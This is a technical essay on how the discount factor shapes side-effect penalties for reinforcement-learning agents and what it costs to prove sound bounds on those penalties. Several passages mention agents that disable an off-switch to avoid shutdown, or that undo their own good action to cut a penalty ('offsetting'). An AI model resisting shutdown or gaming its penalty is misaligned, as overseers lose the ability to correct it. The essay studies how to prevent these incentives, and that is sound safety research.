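# Choosing a discount factor for option-preserving penalties, and what it costs to certify the values they use

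## Penalties for lost options and the values they are built from

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer writes the reward for one task, and anything the designer leaves out has no effect on it. For example, an agent rewarded for carrying a box across a room loses no reward if it knocks over a vase on the way. AI safety researchers call such damage a side effect. Because designers can't list every side effect in advance, several groups have proposed a general penalty for giving up options, meaning states the agent could have reached or other rewards it could have earned from the state it was in.

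Each of these penalties contains a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a far-off option counts. Raising it gives distant losses more weight but also increases the computation needed to prove a guarantee about the penalty's size. A designer who wants such a guarantee therefore has to weigh counting distant losses more heavily against the extra computation.

The standard example comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments. A box stands between the agent and its goal, as in the puzzle game Sokoban. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, and the agent can never get it out. A slightly longer path pushes the box to the right, where the agent can still move it. The suite scores agents on a hidden measure that takes off 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. In the version that *Discovering Agentic Safety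 Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses to test language-model agents, the short route earns 45 points of visible reward but only 35 on the hidden measure, while the detour earns 43 on both. A penalty for lost options therefore has to outweigh the short route's two-point advantage in visible reward.

### The model and its values

A finite Markov decision process is the usual formal description of such a world. It consists of the states, the actions, a reward $r(x,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $x$, and the probability $p(z \mid x,a)$ that the next state is $z$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the box world, a state records the positions of the agent and the box. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state.

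With discount factor $\gamma$, a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The value of a policy from state $x$ is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, and the optimal value function $V^*(x)$ is the largest value that any policy achieves from $x$. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) interprets discounting as a probability $1-\gamma$ that the process stops at each step, as when a robot breaks down, with rewards counting in full until then.

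The weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon, which is 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. This is only a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that hold all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight, which is $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$ rounded up. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 459 steps.

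To compute $V^*$, one starts from any guess $v$ and improves it by looking one step ahead. The Bellman operator $T$ does this for every state at once:

$$(Tv)(x) = \max_a \Big[\, r(x,a) + \gamma \sum_z p(z \mid x,a)\, v(z) \Big].$$

When $\gamma < 1$, $V^*$ is the only function that satisfies $Tv = v$. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) develops this theory with formally verified proofs. Value iteration applies $T$ repeatedly until the values stop changing much.

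### Discounted reachability

An option in the simplest sense is a state the agent could get to. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how available a state $y$ is from a state $x$ by

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If the agent never arrives, $N$ is infinite and the term is 0. The recursion is the Bellman operator again, with no reward along the way and a fixed value at the target:

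$$R(y;y) = 1, \qquad R(x;y) = \gamma \max_a \sum_z p(z \mid x,a)\, R(z;y) \quad \text{for } x \neq y.$$

In the breakdown reading, $R(x;y)$ is the best chance of reaching $y$ before the process stops, so it falls with both delay and the risk of never arriving. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a state that the agent has a one-half chance of reaching on the next step, and no chance of reaching later, has reachability 0.45. This is about the same as a state it is sure to reach in seven or eight steps. At $\gamma = 1$, delay has no effect, and $R(x;y)$ is the highest probability of ever reaching $y$. The penalty's discount factor need not equal the one the agent applies to its task reward.

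### Three ways to charge for a lost option

The crudest charge is $1 - R(s;s')$, the difficulty of getting from the current state $s$ back to a reference state $s'$. It fails in the box world. An agent that pushes the box to the right can push it back, but then stands on the other side of it, so it can't restore the starting state either way and pays the maximum for both routes. Relative reachability repairs this by averaging the loss over all states in the state set $\mathcal{S}$:

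$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big).$$

Because of the truncation at 0, states that have become easier to reach do not reduce the penalty. The agent receives its task reward minus $\beta\, d_{RR}$, where the designer sets the weight $\beta$. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it receives a larger penalty than pushing the box to the right.

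Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at rewards where relative reachability looks at states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which serve only to measure side effects and can be random numbers. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted auxiliary reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards does its best for $R_i$. Attainable utility preservation compares this with the no-op action $\varnothing$, which does nothing:

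$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The denominator, or scale term, makes the penalty roughly independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Because of the absolute value, the penalty applies to gains in auxiliary value as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalize gains to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, then preventing this raises its auxiliary values, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

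The future-task reward turns the charge into a bonus. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, suppose that after the current task the agent will get another one in the same environment, namely to reach some goal state $g_i$, drawn with probability $F(i)$. The bonus in state $s$ is

$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big],$$

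where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy needs from $s$ to $g_i$. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, the probability that the task stops there. A second version adds a reference agent that starts from the baseline state $s'$ and heads for the same goal, and pays out only once both have arrived; the expectation becomes $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}]$. In a deterministic world this is the smaller of the two reachabilities. Subtracting it from the baseline's reachability leaves exactly the truncated loss in $d_{RR}$, which is why the two methods then create the same incentives. With chance in the world they come apart, since the expected minimum of two random quantities can be lower than either expectation.

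All three methods compare the agent's conduct with a baseline, the state or course of action that stands for the agent having had no effect. (The first version of the future-task reward has no baseline and works less well as a result.) If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every departure from it, including changes it didn't cause, so it has a reason to block other people's changes. In one test world of Krakovna and colleagues, it takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. An inaction baseline, the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing since the start, removes that incentive but creates another. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of the belt is still penalized afterwards for the difference between a saved vase and a broken one, and can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues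 compare each action with doing nothing for the latest step only, so that each action is penalized once. Because some harm comes late, this stepwise baseline also requires a simulation of what follows. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues argued for inaction from the start instead, because under the stepwise baseline an agent that has opened a door to the wind has no reason to close it before a vase blows over. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the side-effects literature uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance.

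*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the future-task and attainable-utility methods protect the agent's own options, so they protect other people's interests only as far as those interests overlap with the agent's options.

### A world with four states

In a simplified box world, only the position of the box matters, and there are four positions: left, middle, right and corner. In one step, the agent can leave the box alone or move it one place in either direction along the row formed by left, middle and right. Only from the middle can it push the box into the corner, where it stays. Every move succeeds, so each reachability is $\gamma$ to the power of the shortest distance.

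| Target | From middle | From right | From corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | $\gamma$ | $\gamma^2$ | 0 |
| middle | 1 | $\gamma$ | 0 |
| right | $\gamma$ | 1 | 0 |
| corner | $\gamma$ | $\gamma^2$ | 1 |

The box starts in the middle, and doing nothing leaves it there, so the middle is the baseline state. After a push into the corner, the agent has lost 1 on the target "middle" and $\gamma$ each on "left" and "right". On the target "corner" it has gained, and the truncation sets that term to 0. Relative reachability gives

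$$d_{RR}(\text{corner};\text{middle}) = \frac{1 + 2\gamma}{4},$$

which is 0.70 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A push to the right loses $1-\gamma$ on "middle" and $\gamma - \gamma^2$ each on "left" and "corner", in total $(1-\gamma)(1+2\gamma)/4$, or 0.07. The push that the agent can undo costs $1-\gamma$ times as much as the push that it can't.

The future-task reward with a baseline is consistent with this. Without the factors $\beta$ and $D$, and with all four goals equally likely, the reward is 0.925 if the box stays put and 0.225 once the box is in the corner, a drop of 0.70.

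Attainable utility preservation can be applied here with a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the box spends on the left. Doing nothing for a step and then moving the box there has a value of $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 8.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The corner push loses all of this value, and the push to the right loses 0.81. Dividing by the scale term gives penalties of 1 and 0.1, so the ratio is again $1-\gamma$. Before scaling, however, auxiliary values grow with the effective horizon (at $\gamma = 0.99$ the 8.1 becomes 98), while reachabilities never exceed 1, so an error of 0.01 is not equally serious in the two cases.

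### What a proof about a penalty has to establish

With four states, one can read the penalties off a table. Larger worlds need an algorithm, and relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, which means a million values for a thousand states. Krakovna and colleagues call the exact measure intractable for anything more complex than gridworlds. Their agents estimated reachability from the transitions they encountered, using an update rule that assumes a deterministic world. This is fine for an experiment on incentives, but the estimates have no stated error.

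Verifying a penalty also requires an explicit world model, a Markov decision process with all its states, actions and probabilities written out, and a proof that the penalty for a given action in a given state is above or below some number. For example, one might prove that the corner push has a penalty of at least 0.6.

Running value iteration until the numbers settle doesn't prove that they are close to the true values. For undiscounted reachability, *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) explains that the $k$-th round gives the probability of reaching the target within $k$ steps, so the result approaches the true probability from below and omits the chance of reaching the target later. In *Optimistic Value Iteration*, Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) give a five-state example with a stopping threshold of 0.05. After four rounds the largest change is 0.02 and the algorithm stops at 0.42, although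 the true probability is 0.5. They write that the threshold has in general "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error. In *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues built a harder case, in which the agent must move along a chain of states and each step has an even chance of sending it back to the start. With chains of 20 states, two established verification programs running plain value iteration returned 0.247 and 0.500 for the smallest and largest probability of success, when the correct values are 1/3 and 2/3.

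Those failures concern $\gamma = 1$. With discounting, the Bellman operator is a contraction (it shrinks the distance between any two inputs by at least the factor $\gamma$), so a small last change does bound the error. The bound can still be much larger than the change. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, so its value is 100. If value iteration starts from 0, the change first falls below 0.01 in round 460, when the estimate is still 0.98 too low.

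Because these penalties are built from differences, underestimating the reachabilities from the baseline state makes the penalty too low, while underestimating those from the current state makes it too high.

A proof therefore works with sound bounds, a lower number $L$ and an upper number $U$ that provably enclose the true value. The distance between them is the width. For reachability one can start a lower estimate at 0 and an upper estimate at 1, improve both, and stop when they are close enough. The bounds carry over to each term of relative reachability:

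$$\max\big(L(s';x) - U(s;x),\, 0\big) \;\le\; \text{loss on } x \;\le\; \max\big(U(s';x) - L(s;x),\, 0\big).$$

If every reachability has width at most $w$, each loss has width at most $2w$, and so does their average. In the four-state world at $\gamma = 0.9$, a width of 0.05 is easily narrow enough to distinguish 0.70 from 0.07. Attainable utility preservation also needs a positive lower bound on the scale term because it divides by that term.

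A proof that an algorithm is correct does not rule out bugs in the code that runs it. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) write that verification tools can give wrong results because of bugs, unsound algorithms and shortcuts, floating-point rounding, or errors in outside software. They propose that tools also produce a certificate, which is data that a small independent checker can use to confirm the bounds without repeating the computation.

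This kind of verification is part of a larger proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee has three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states in the model's terms which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. The paper mentions linear inequalities on reachability probabilities as one possible form of specification, and a cap on lost options is similar. It rates verifiers from 0 to 10 and puts a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this line of work in its agenda but warns that world models with formal guarantees remain hard to construct. A penalty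 over a finite, fully written-out process is about the easiest case for the proposal.

A designer still has to choose the discount factor. The experiments behind these penalties mostly used 0.99 or 0.996, which give effective horizons of 100 and 250 steps, but their agents didn't have to prove bounds on the values they used. In the four-state world, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the penalty for the push to the right from 0.07 to about 0.007. Proving that this smaller penalty is above zero requires bounding reachabilities to within roughly a hundredth. Which discount factor should a designer choose when the penalty must come with sound bounds, and how much proof effort does each choice require?

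## What the discount factor makes a penalty notice

Suppose every move succeeds and the agent could reach some option from the baseline state in $d$ steps, which gives the option a reachability of $\gamma^d$. If an action puts the option out of reach for good, its reachability drops to 0 and the loss is $\gamma^d$. If the action only makes the route $k$ steps longer, the loss is

$$\gamma^d - \gamma^{d+k} = \gamma^d(1-\gamma^k).$$

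Relative reachability divides both losses by the number of states, which doesn't affect how they compare.

A permanent loss counts half as much each time the distance grows by $h$ steps, where $\gamma^h = 1/2$. Taking logarithms gives this half-life:

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

The half-life, the delay at which a loss counts half as much as an immediate one, is about 7 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. For discount factors near 1, it is roughly 0.69 times the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. A permanent loss that begins one effective horizon away counts about 0.37 times as much as one that begins now, and at five effective horizons it counts less than 0.01 times as much.

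Raising the discount factor always increases the weight of a permanent loss, but it can increase or decrease the weight of a delay. Delaying an option $d$ steps away by $k$ steps loses $\gamma^d(1-\gamma^k)$, and as $\gamma$ rises, the first factor grows while the second shrinks. For a one-step delay, the loss is largest at $\gamma = d/(d+1)$, where the effective horizon is $d+1$ steps. If the option is 100 steps away, the loss peaks at only 0.0037, when $\gamma$ is about 0.990. It then falls towards zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

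The same algebra appears in *ProCredit* (2026), which concerns the training of AI agents that work in turns. Inserting one turn that changes nothing lowers the credit for earlier turns by $1-\gamma$ times the discounted value of the rewards still to come. The reduction is 5% of that value at $\gamma = 0.95$ and zero at $\gamma = 1$. In the paper's experiments, discounting led models to use fewer turns, and accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard tasks. The experiments show that a small loss of credit per step can change behavior, although they did not involve side effects.

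### When a delay outweighs a loss

Suppose a designer cares about two options, a storeroom 500 steps away and a tool one step away. One plan cuts off the storeroom for good. Another leaves the tool one step farther away. At $\gamma = 0.99$, losing the storeroom counts as $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$ and the delay counts as $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, so the plan that cuts off the storeroom gets the smaller penalty. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the loss counts as 0.61 and the delay as 0.0010, so the penalty for cutting off the storeroom is about 600 times the penalty for the delay.

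In general, a permanent loss at distance $d$ outweighs a one-step delay of an adjacent option when $\gamma^d > \gamma(1-\gamma)$, or

$$\gamma^{d-1} > 1-\gamma.$$

| $\gamma$ | Half-life in steps | Loss 500 steps away | One-step delay of an adjacent option | Farthest loss that outweighs the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | about $10^{-23}$ | 0.09 | 22 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.0066 | 0.0099 | 459 steps |
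| 0.996 | 173 | 0.13 | 0.0040 | 1,378 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.61 | 0.0010 | 6,905 steps |

The last column grows faster than the effective horizon because a higher discount factor gives more weight to the loss and less to the delay.

Most actions delay many options at once, which makes the comparison less favorable. Picture an agent in a corridor with 99 cells behind it, where its own cell and each of those cells is an option. One step forward puts all 100 of them one step farther away, and the losses add up to

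$$(1-\gamma)(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{99}) = 1-\gamma^{100}.$$

The penalty for taking one step is almost 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.63 at 0.99 and 0.10 at 0.999. The penalty for permanently losing a single option 50 steps ahead is 0.005, 0.61 and 0.95 respectively. The first penalty is therefore nearly 200 times the second at 0.9, about equal to it at 0.99, and about a tenth of it at 0.999.

Relative reachability over all states is partly protected against this. The baseline state is itself one of the options, at distance 0, so any action that makes it unreachable loses a full 1 on that term. An irreversible action is therefore always penalized, however low the discount factor. This doesn't help the penalty rank two irreversible actions, as in the original box world, where the agent can't restore the starting state whichever way it pushes the box. Both actions lose the same 1, so the ranking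 depends on the remaining states, many of which may be far away.

The protection also disappears if the designer doesn't count every state. Krakovna and colleagues suggest computing the penalty over a set of representative states to make the method practical in larger worlds. If that set leaves out the baseline state, a loss 500 steps away may be the only term that separates a harmful action from a harmless one.

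In attainable utility preservation, the scale term changes the effect of distance without removing it. With a single auxiliary reward, the factor $\gamma^d$ appears in both the penalty and the scale term and cancels out, so the complete loss of a distant reward gives a scaled penalty of 1. With several auxiliary rewards, the denominator sums over all of them, so rewards the agent can collect nearby dominate the total and a distant one contributes little.

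### Steps and seconds

These formulas count steps, and whoever builds the world model decides how long a step lasts. A discount factor can't be interpreted without that duration. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) gives the example of a robot that samples every 30 milliseconds. A discount factor of 0.5 per second looks very low, but for that robot it is about 0.98 per step.

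If each step of a model is split into $m$ shorter steps, the discount factor must become $\gamma^{1/m}$ to keep the same weights. In a warehouse model with one-second steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a permanent loss one minute away has a weight of 0.55. If the steps are shortened to a tenth of a second and $\gamma$ stays at 0.99, the same loss is 600 steps away and has a weight of 0.002. Restoring its weight requires $\gamma = 0.99^{0.1} \approx 0.999$. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) rescales the discount factor in this way even in comparison runs that leave the other settings unchanged, "to prevent unfair shortsightedness".

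A coarser time step allows a smaller discount factor for the same horizon in seconds, but the model then can't represent events within a step, such as a door that opens and shuts again.

Short steps create another difficulty for attainable utility preservation. De Asis and Sutton cite earlier work showing that, as steps get shorter, the value of taking an action in a state approaches the value of the state. One brief action changes little, since the agent can do something else a moment later. The penalty is calculated from differences between these action values, so the penalty for each step shrinks too, and a slow-moving disaster produces many small penalties.

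### The chance that the task continues

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) interpret the discount factor $\gamma$ in the future-task reward as the probability that the current task continues after each step. A task then lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, so a designer whose tasks take around 100 steps would choose 0.99.

This interpretation also fixes the total weight of the bonus. In a task that ends after $T$ steps, each earlier state has weight $1-\gamma$ and the final state has weight 1, and the agent discounts both by the time at which they occur. The weights add up to

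$$(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}) + \gamma^T = 1.$$

An action that lowers the expected value of future tasks by $L$ from beginning to end therefore incurs a total penalty of $\beta L$, regardless of $T$ and $\gamma$. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline instead penalizes the agent by $\beta L$ at every step. If the agent discounts its own rewards by $\gamma$ too, the total is $\beta L(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. For a 500-step task, this is about $99\,\beta L$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $394\,\beta L$ at 0.999. Raising both discount factors makes the penalty larger relative to a one-off task reward, so the designer may have to lower $\beta$.

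The continuation reading uses one number for both how long the current task lasts and how far away the goals of later tasks will be, but the first is a poor predictor of the second. A cleaning job may take 100 steps on average, and the next job may still need a storeroom 500 steps away.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, separate the two. Their agent starts without knowing the true reward function, and at each step there is a fixed probability $p$ that a human reveals it. They prove that, until then, the agent does best by maximizing

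$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s)],$$

where the expectations run over the reward functions that might be the true one. It should discount $R'$ by $(1-p)\gamma$, while the values $V^*_R$ inside the formula still use $\gamma$. For designers who know only the average time until they will correct the agent, the paper recommends setting $p$ to 1 divided by that time.

Suppose the designers expect to correct the agent after 100 steps and choose $\gamma = 0.999$ for the options. The agent then plans its current behavior with a discount factor of about 0.989, an effective horizon of 91 steps, while the discounting of its options has a half-life of 693 steps. Even when the task is short, the designers can therefore use a high discount factor inside the penalty, chosen based on how far away the options that need protection are.

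### Harm that arrives later

Some actions do no damage until many steps later. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase stays intact until the belt carries it to the edge. The stepwise baseline misses the breakage unless the penalty also accounts for later states. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two inaction rollouts, which are the sequences of states that follow if the agent does nothing. One starts from the current state and the other from the baseline state.

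In a deterministic world, let $I(s)$ be the state that follows $s$ after one step of inaction, and $I^k(s)$ the state after $k$ such steps. For an option $x$ whose value in state $s$ is $V_x(s)$, the rollout value is

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x(I^k(s)).$$

The weights add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the option's value along the rollout. The stepwise penalty compares these averages, whereas the ordinary penalty compares $V_x$ itself.

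The rollout introduces a second discount. Let $\gamma_r$ be the discount factor inside reachability, and suppose an action leads, $m$ steps later, to the permanent loss of an option that would otherwise stay $d$ steps away. The two rollouts differ only from step $m$ on, and the loss is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=m}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\gamma_r^d = \gamma^m\gamma_r^d.$$

If the two discount factors are equal, the weight of a loss depends on the sum of the wait before the harm and the distance to the option. At 0.99, losing an option 50 steps away has a weight of 0.61 if the loss is immediate and 0.08 if it happens after 200 steps. Setting $\gamma_r = 1$ removes the effect of distance but leaves the factor $\gamma^m$ for the wait, so a designer who wants slow harms to count has to raise both discount factors.

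For computation it helps to have the rollout value as a recursion. Taking the first term out of the sum gives

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)V_x(s) + \gamma\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x(I^{k+1}(s)),$$

and the second part is $\gamma$ times the rollout value of $I(s)$. Hence

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)V_x(s) + \gamma\,RV_x(I(s)).$$

The recursion printed in the relative reachability paper is $(1-\gamma)\big(V_x(s) + \gamma\,RV_x(I(s))\big)$, which appears to contain an extra factor of $1-\gamma$ in its second term. We can check this in a world that stays the same when the agent does nothing. There $I(s) = s$ and every term in the average is $V_x(s)$, so the rollout value should also be $V_x(s)$. The derived recursion gives this value, but the printed one gives $V_x(s)$ times $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma+\gamma^2)$, which is about 1% of the correct value at $\gamma = 0.99$. The printed recursion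 also multiplies the weight by $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ for each step of waiting, or 0.0099 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so harm that arrives two steps later gets almost no weight.

The neighboring recursion, for the cruder measure that looks only at the way back to the baseline state, has the same extra factor and also has $R$ where $1-R$ should be. Its definition leads to

$$d(s;s') = (1-\gamma)\big(1-R(s;s')\big) + \gamma\,d(I(s);I(s')).$$

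Both definitions in the paper are sound, and the errors may be only in the printed recursions, so anyone implementing the penalty should start from the definitions.

Turner and colleagues avoid a second discount by comparing the rollouts at a single moment. Their planning agents take an action, do nothing until step 9 and compare the auxiliary values there. Harm that has arrived by step 9 is not discounted further for its delay, but the rollout gives no weight to harm that only inaction after step 9 would cause. To show why some look-ahead is necessary, the paper uses an off-switch that shuts the agent down unless the agent disables it within two steps. If the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is on, comparing single steps gives a penalty of at most 1 for disabling the switch, because after one idle step the agent could still disable it on the next. Comparing with actual shutdown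 gives a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the paper's default of $\gamma = 0.996$.

### What remains as the discount factor approaches 1

In a deterministic world, relative reachability penalizes the permanent loss of a state $d$ steps away by $\gamma^d$, and a delay of $k$ steps in reaching it by $\gamma^d(1-\gamma^k)$. For any fixed $d$ and $k$, the first penalty tends to 1 and the second to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma = 1$, every permanent loss therefore receives the full penalty, whatever its distance, and a delay receives none. Krakovna and colleagues prove that discounted reachability also tends to its value at $\gamma = 1$ when the world involves chance. How close a discount factor below 1 comes to this limit depends on the distances in the model.

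Auxiliary values have no such limit, because they usually grow without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The scaled penalty does have one. The argument starts from a bound proved by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Suppose the agent can travel between two states $s$ and $s'$ in at most $k$ steps in either direction, with certainty. Then for any reward function with values between 0 and 1,

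$$|V^*(s) - V^*(s')| \le \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} \le k.$$

At worst, an agent in the less favorable state collects no reward on the way to the more favorable one and then does as well as if it had started there, so it loses at most $k$ steps' worth of reward.

Now consider a world in which the agent can always get back to every state. The difference between acting and doing nothing stays below some fixed number of steps' reward. Meanwhile each auxiliary value $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ grows like $g_i/(1-\gamma)$, where $g_i$ is the best average reward per step that the agent can sustain in the long run. If $g$ is the mean of the $g_i$ and is positive, the scaled penalty is at most about

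$$\frac{k\,(1-\gamma)}{g},$$

which tends to 0. With $k = 10$ and $g = 0.8$, the bound is 0.125 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.0125 at 0.999.

After an irreversible action, the agent may never recover its former average. The scaled penalty then tends, as $\gamma$ approaches 1, to the change in the long-run averages as a share of their total. In the four-state box world, suppose each auxiliary reward gives every position of the box an independent random number between 0 and 1. Before the corner push, the agent can sustain the highest of the four numbers, which is 0.8 on average. Afterwards it can get only the corner's number, which is 0.5 on average. With many such rewards, the penalty for the corner push therefore approaches a value near $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$, while the penalty for the push to the right goes to 0.

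An irreversible action can still escape the penalty, however. If an auxiliary reward is highest in the corner, pushing the box there loses no value in the long run and only gets the agent to the best state sooner, so the scaled penalty computed from that reward alone vanishes as well. In the four-state world, a random reward is highest in the corner with probability 1/4, so the chance that five independent rewards all are is about 1 in 1,000. Turner and colleagues found that five random rewards were enough in their gridworld version of the box problem.

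*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* drops the scale term and divides the penalty by the number of auxiliary rewards. The penalty for a reversible action then no longer goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, though it stays below $k$. The penalty for an irreversible action that lowers the long-run average grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The ratio between the two changes with $\gamma$ as before, but a penalty weight $\lambda$ tuned at $\gamma = 0.97$ will generally be far too large at $\gamma = 0.999$.

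### What the gridworld experiments found

Two early sets of experiments varied the discount factor. Krakovna and colleagues compared reachability with $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and $\gamma_r = 1$, testing each value with several baselines and with penalties on either losses only or all changes. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. For each combination, they tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best at the end. They averaged results over 20 runs, on a scale where 1 means the desired behavior and 0 means the unsafe behavior.

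The discount factor made a clear difference in the Vase environment, the conveyor-belt world in which saving the vase earns 50 points. Episodes last 20 steps and movement is free. With the inaction baseline and a penalty on losses only, relative reachability at $\gamma_r = 0.99$ scored 0 because the agent put the vase back after saving it, which is called offsetting. At $\gamma_r = 1$, the agent left the vase alone.

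The delay formula explains the difference. In the baseline the vase breaks, so states with a broken vase can be reached quickly. An agent that has saved the vase can still reach those states, but only after putting it back, so at $\gamma_r = 0.99$ it receives a small penalty for the delay. At $\gamma_r = 1$ a delay adds no penalty, so the agent has nothing to offset. When the penalty covered gains as well as losses, the agent put the vase back even at $\gamma_r = 1$, because saving the vase makes new states reachable.

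Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 would presumably not have removed the incentive to offset. The delay terms would be about a tenth as large, but once the agent has its 50 points, it has nothing else to gain, so even a tiny penalty can make offsetting worthwhile. A discount factor of exactly 1 removed the incentive, and so did switching to the stepwise baseline, with which every penalty performed well at both settings. In the Sushi environment the choice of discount factor made little difference, and in the box world relative reachability came close to the best score with every baseline.

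The researchers left out attainable utility at $\gamma_r = 1$ because of convergence problems, which are expected because an undiscounted sum of rewards over an endless future usually has no finite value. They suspected that convergence problems also caused one odd result, in which attainable utility at $\gamma_r = 0.99$, with a penalty only on losses, avoided offsetting some of the time.

Turner and colleagues varied the discount factor more finely, along with the penalty weight and the number of auxiliary rewards. By default, their agent learned 30 random auxiliary rewards. It explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly followed its learned policy for another 2,000. Each episode lasted at most 20 steps. In Options, their name for the box world, the agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal. The researchers subtracted 2 points if it had pushed the box into the corner, but the agent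 did not see this deduction.

Low discount factors produced what the paper calls a substantial movement penalty, because the auxiliary values then depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings. This is the corridor effect, in which a short horizon makes each step away from a rewarding cell look like a serious loss. Results in Options were best at about $\gamma = 0.996$ and got worse as $\gamma$ approached 1. Turner and colleagues attribute the decline to sample complexity, meaning the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values accurately.

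If that explanation is right, 0.996 was the best value more because of the learning procedure and its 6,000 episodes than because of the penalty. An agent that computes its auxiliary values from an explicit world model avoids that cause of the decline because it doesn't need to gather experience, but it needs more computation when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

Newer work on learning makes the explanation plausible. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) trained agents on the dungeon game NetHack for 8 billion steps at different discount factors. With PPO, a standard learning algorithm, scores rose steadily as $\gamma$ increased to 0.9995 and collapsed above that, probably because estimates of the total reward became too noisy. That peak is far above 0.996, so the discount factor at which learning breaks down evidently depends on the task and the method.

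Lowering the discount factor doesn't always solve these learning problems. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that this isn't feasible when a task requires many steps and rewards are sparse, such as reaching a distant goal. Discounted reachability is such a task, with a single reward on arrival.

### Why short episodes are not enough

An agent in a 20-step episode meets few distant options. A permanent loss 20 steps away has a weight of 0.82 at $\gamma = 0.99$, 0.92 at 0.996 and 0.98 at 0.999. The loss keeps most of its weight at all three settings, so tests of this length reveal almost nothing about losses hundreds of steps away, where the settings differ most. These tests can detect a discount factor that is too low for nearby options, since the same loss has a weight of only 0.12 at 0.9, and incentives that come from small delays, as in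 the Vase environment.

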